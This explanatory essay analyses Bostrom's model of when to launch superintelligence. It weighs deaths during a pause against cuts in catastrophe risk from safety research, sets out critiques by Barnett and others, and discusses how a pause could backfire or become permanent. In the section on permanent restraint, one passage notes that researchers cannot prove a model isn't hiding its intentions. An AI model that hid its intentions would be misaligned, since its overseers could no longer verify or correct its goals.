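Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of catastrophe today, and r the rate at which safety research reduces it. Someone who launches after t years can expect to live for

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

years. The first term is the time lived before launch. The second is the chance of surviving until launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the remaining risk has fallen to

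(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, this threshold is about 19%. At a risk of 20%, another year of research lowers the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and four fifths of them would have survived a launch, so waiting also loses about 2% of people, which roughly cancels the gain.

| Yearly cut in risk | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% | Risk at which to launch |
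|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

The case for an early launch is stronger when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. When progress is slow, a year of waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the people who die during that year. When it is fast, researchers soon remove most of the risk, so waiting longer would reduce it only slightly. If the risk starts at 50%, the longest justified wait is about 9.6 years, which occurs when research cuts the risk by roughly 8% a year.

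Bostrom's model can support a longer delay than any frontier company has proposed, although people often cite it against delay. With the figures from Gan's scenario (a 75% starting risk, cut by about 65% a year), Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 3.4 years. Amodei has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days per model.

Some of the results depend heavily on how people value future life. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately. If people discount future years by 3% a year, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after launch is also twice as good, the best wait falls back to zero, and if people also value extra years less as they accumulate, it rises to 4.4 years. With safety progress of 50% a year, the best wait stays between 3.2 and 3.9 years under the same changes.

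### Going fast and then stopping

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of becoming superintelligent, when researchers can study the system itself and use it to help them. In one scenario, the risk that launching the system would kill everyone falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the following year, 5% for the next five years and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and roughly halves the risk. Developers who started with a 50% risk would therefore launch with a risk of about 26%.

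Bostrom sums up his approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If that system were still five years away and the risk were 20%, the best course in his model would be to skip the five years, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

The strategy depends on being able to pause at the end. Bostrom's calculation includes no competitor, and a 1.3-year pause is longer than the 12 months that the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up. Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China were equally advanced, they might both suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

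His main calculation also assumes that a finished system does no harm before it is launched. In a variant he considers where deaths double while the system waits, the best pauses are shorter. A late pause would also give a trailing competitor more to copy.

### What the waiting times depend on

Bostrom's model greatly overstates how many people die while waiting. A constant death rate of 1/40 would kill 2.5% of the population in the first year, or about 200 million people. In reality, about 0.75% die each year, or 170,000 people a day. Bostrom's rate gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it assumes the same risk of death every year, whereas most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now.

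The death rate matters a lot for short delays. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait in Bostrom's model is eight months. Putting the actual death rate into the same formula lengthens the wait to about 11 years, or about nine if the rate rises to 1% as today's population ages. Correcting the death rate therefore considerably strengthens the case for waiting, even for someone who cares only about people now alive.

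At Bostrom's original death rate, the eight-month wait would also become about 11 years if a successful launch raised life expectancy to 60 years instead of 1,400. Fewer people would die during the wait if medicine improved without superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, people who became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years could then wait 50 years at the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years today. A pause that allowed medical research with existing AI to continue, as the MIRI draft treaty would, might bring some of that improvement.

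Bostrom also considers whether people who die during a delay might be revived. He thinks there is a decent chance that existing cryonic methods preserve people well enough for that, but hardly anyone uses them.

The best launch date differs between people. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. By Bostrom's formula, someone with ten years left should want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are badly off would favour an earlier launch, because they tend to have less time left and less to lose.

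The most important assumption in Bostrom's model is that only the length and quality of the lives of people now alive matter. The researcher Jan Kulveit objects that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, compares the model to advice for someone who doesn't mind killing others to avoid dying. Bostrom answers that he doesn't endorse the assumption as a complete ethical view, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one.

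A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated how much longer the wait before launch would be if people were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that fell by a tenth each year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy was still 1,008 years, down from 1,120, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%.

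### Counting future generations

In 2003, Bostrom argued that utilitarians should care much more about safety than speed. He assumed that future people count as much as living ones and that civilisation could spread through space and last for billions of years. If it lasted a billion years, a ten-million-year delay would lose 1% of its value, about the same loss as from one percentage point of extinction risk. On this view, even the 62 million deaths during a one-year delay matter less than a tiny reduction in risk.

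Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who studied compute caps) objects that this argument works for asteroids but not necessarily for AI. An asteroid that wiped out humanity could leave nobody to settle other galaxies, but AIs that did so might settle them. If the AIs' lives were as worthwhile as ours, an impartial utilitarian would see little loss in their replacing us. Barnett thinks many people who favour delay on supposedly utilitarian grounds are really motivated by attachment to the human species.

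He thinks extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, and he weighs it against the deaths caused by delay. In his example, a ten-year pause cuts the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%, but about 680 million people, or 8.3% of the population, die in the meantime. Among people now alive, the pause would therefore lose far more lives than it would be expected to save. He also rejects giving future people full weight, because the billions now alive would then hardly count.

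Critics reply that nobody knows whether such AIs would be conscious or would value anything worth valuing. Barnett answers that an AI civilisation could just as well turn out better than ours. But people know from experience that human lives can be worth living, and they have no comparable evidence about AIs. People can also expect their descendants, who inherit their genes and culture, to share many of their values. Preferring a human future therefore needn't be mere prejudice, though Barnett is right that defenders of delay should argue for that preference openly.

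Barnett's numerical example depends heavily on how much a pause reduces the risk from AI. If a pause prevents no other harm, it saves more people alive today than die because of the delay only if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points for each year it lasts. Barnett's example assumes a cut of 0.1 points, whereas the 12-month pause in one of Gan's simulations cut the risk by 55 points. Barnett concedes that his case for going faster depends largely on the risk being low.

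### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits. The table combines some of them and adds possible replies.

| How it could backfire | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| The pause comes too early and makes people less willing to pause later | This was a greater worry in 2023, when models were weaker |
| Bad rules slow useful products without reducing the main dangers | Governments can write bad rules without a pause too |
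| Work moves underground, abroad or into the military | The pause should cover other countries and military projects |
| Countries cheat on a treaty or fight over accusations of cheating | Inspectors can reduce both dangers |
| A recession makes people more hostile to one another | Companies could keep selling existing AI |
| Existing AI and other threats remain dangerous for longer | Stronger AI may add more danger than it removes |
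| Enforcement pushes governments towards totalitarianism | Governments control nuclear material without it |
| Unused chips and methods cause a rush afterwards | Governments can limit chips or restart gradually |
| A temporary pause becomes permanent | Lawmakers can set an expiry date |
| People ignore the warnings, no disaster follows, and those who gave them lose credibility | They can warn of a risk without predicting a date |
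| Campaigning intensifies rivalry between countries, radicalises some supporters and unites the industry against safety researchers | Much of this is happening without a pause |

Most of the list describes failed pauses rather than pauses as such, as people often respond. But governments can only attempt a pause, and the attempt might fail. Campaigning for a pause is enough to cause what the last two rows describe, even if no government attempts one.

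Bostrom doesn't say how likely any of these outcomes are. Adding them all up would exaggerate the danger, because a pause that everybody evades is unlikely to also become permanent. He also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research from people who want an alternative to pausing.

### Moratoria that ended and bans that lasted

In 2023, Barnett estimated a 10–50% chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no end date. He thought they might ban it outright, keep extending a temporary pause, or regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it. He cited earlier moratoria as evidence that a pause could end quickly or become a lasting ban.

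| Moratorium | What happened |
|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists voluntarily stopped some gene-splicing experiments, agreed on precautions in 1975 and resumed |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | The US government stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, resumed in 2017 with case-by-case review, and suspended funding again in 2025 |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States followed. A 1963 treaty banned all but underground tests |
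| Human cloning, from 1997 | Many countries banned it after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, and the bans have lasted |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | The government closed its oldest reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident, then decided to abandon nuclear power. The last reactors closed in 2023 |

Barnett counts the nuclear test moratorium as a pause that became permanent, but it collapsed in under three years. The treaty that followed lasted partly because it let the nuclear powers keep testing underground. The German case is also less clear than it looks, because an earlier government had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power.

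Human cloning is the best example of a lasting ban, but few people want to clone humans. Companies and armies badly want better AI, so an AI pause is more likely to collapse than a cloning ban. The American ban on strep A vaccine trials is a more worrying precedent, because it lasted a long time even though many people stood to benefit from a vaccine.

In the recombinant DNA and gain-of-function cases, work resumed once scientists or officials agreed on a procedure for approving it. An AI pause with no such procedure would be harder to end.

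### How restraint could become permanent

A requirement to prove that AI is safe could become a permanent ban without anyone intending it. Barnett points out that researchers can't currently prove that a model isn't hiding its intentions, and he doubts they will be able to within decades. If an overhang built up during the pause, officials who feared a sudden jump in capability would have another reason to extend it.

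Officials might also keep putting off the decision to launch. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water each time. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may prefer to leave the launch to the next. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he worries that a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion could keep delaying.

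Enforcement measures that keep a pause from collapsing can also keep it from ending. Inspectors would have to watch more people as AI methods improved, and Barnett argues that a pause lasting many decades would probably require a global police state. Critics reply that governments would abandon the pause before they accepted a police state. That seems likely at first, but an agency with strong surveillance powers could make it harder for people to change their minds about the pause.

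Even a modest chance that a pause becomes permanent can outweigh the benefit of waiting. In the option-value example with no rival, waiting is worth 89 and building now is worth 80. For someone who counts only living people and accepts the 1,400-year figure, a permanent pause is worth about 3% of a safe launch. Building now is then the better choice if the chance of a permanent pause is above roughly 10%.

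If a pause overran by 50 years, most people alive today would die before it ended. For them it would be almost as bad as a permanent pause, though not for future generations.

### Expiry dates

A pause could end automatically unless lawmakers voted to renew it, so its supporters would have to make their case again. This would prevent a pause from continuing through neglect, but lawmakers could still renew it if the public stayed afraid. In 2015, the US Congress used a one-year spending law to bar the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of heritable embryo editing, and it kept renewing the ban.

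Bostrom thinks a pause is less likely to last too long if it begins as a practical measure rather than as part of a political movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful. Lawmakers could also make each renewal harder than the last, for instance by requiring a larger majority, and could require safety researchers to report what they had learned since the previous vote. They would still need to say in advance what evidence, short of proof, would justify resuming work.

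Setting a fixed end date for a pause is also risky, because safety research may not be ready by then and companies can stockpile chips and data to race once the pause ends. The restart would therefore still have to be gradual.
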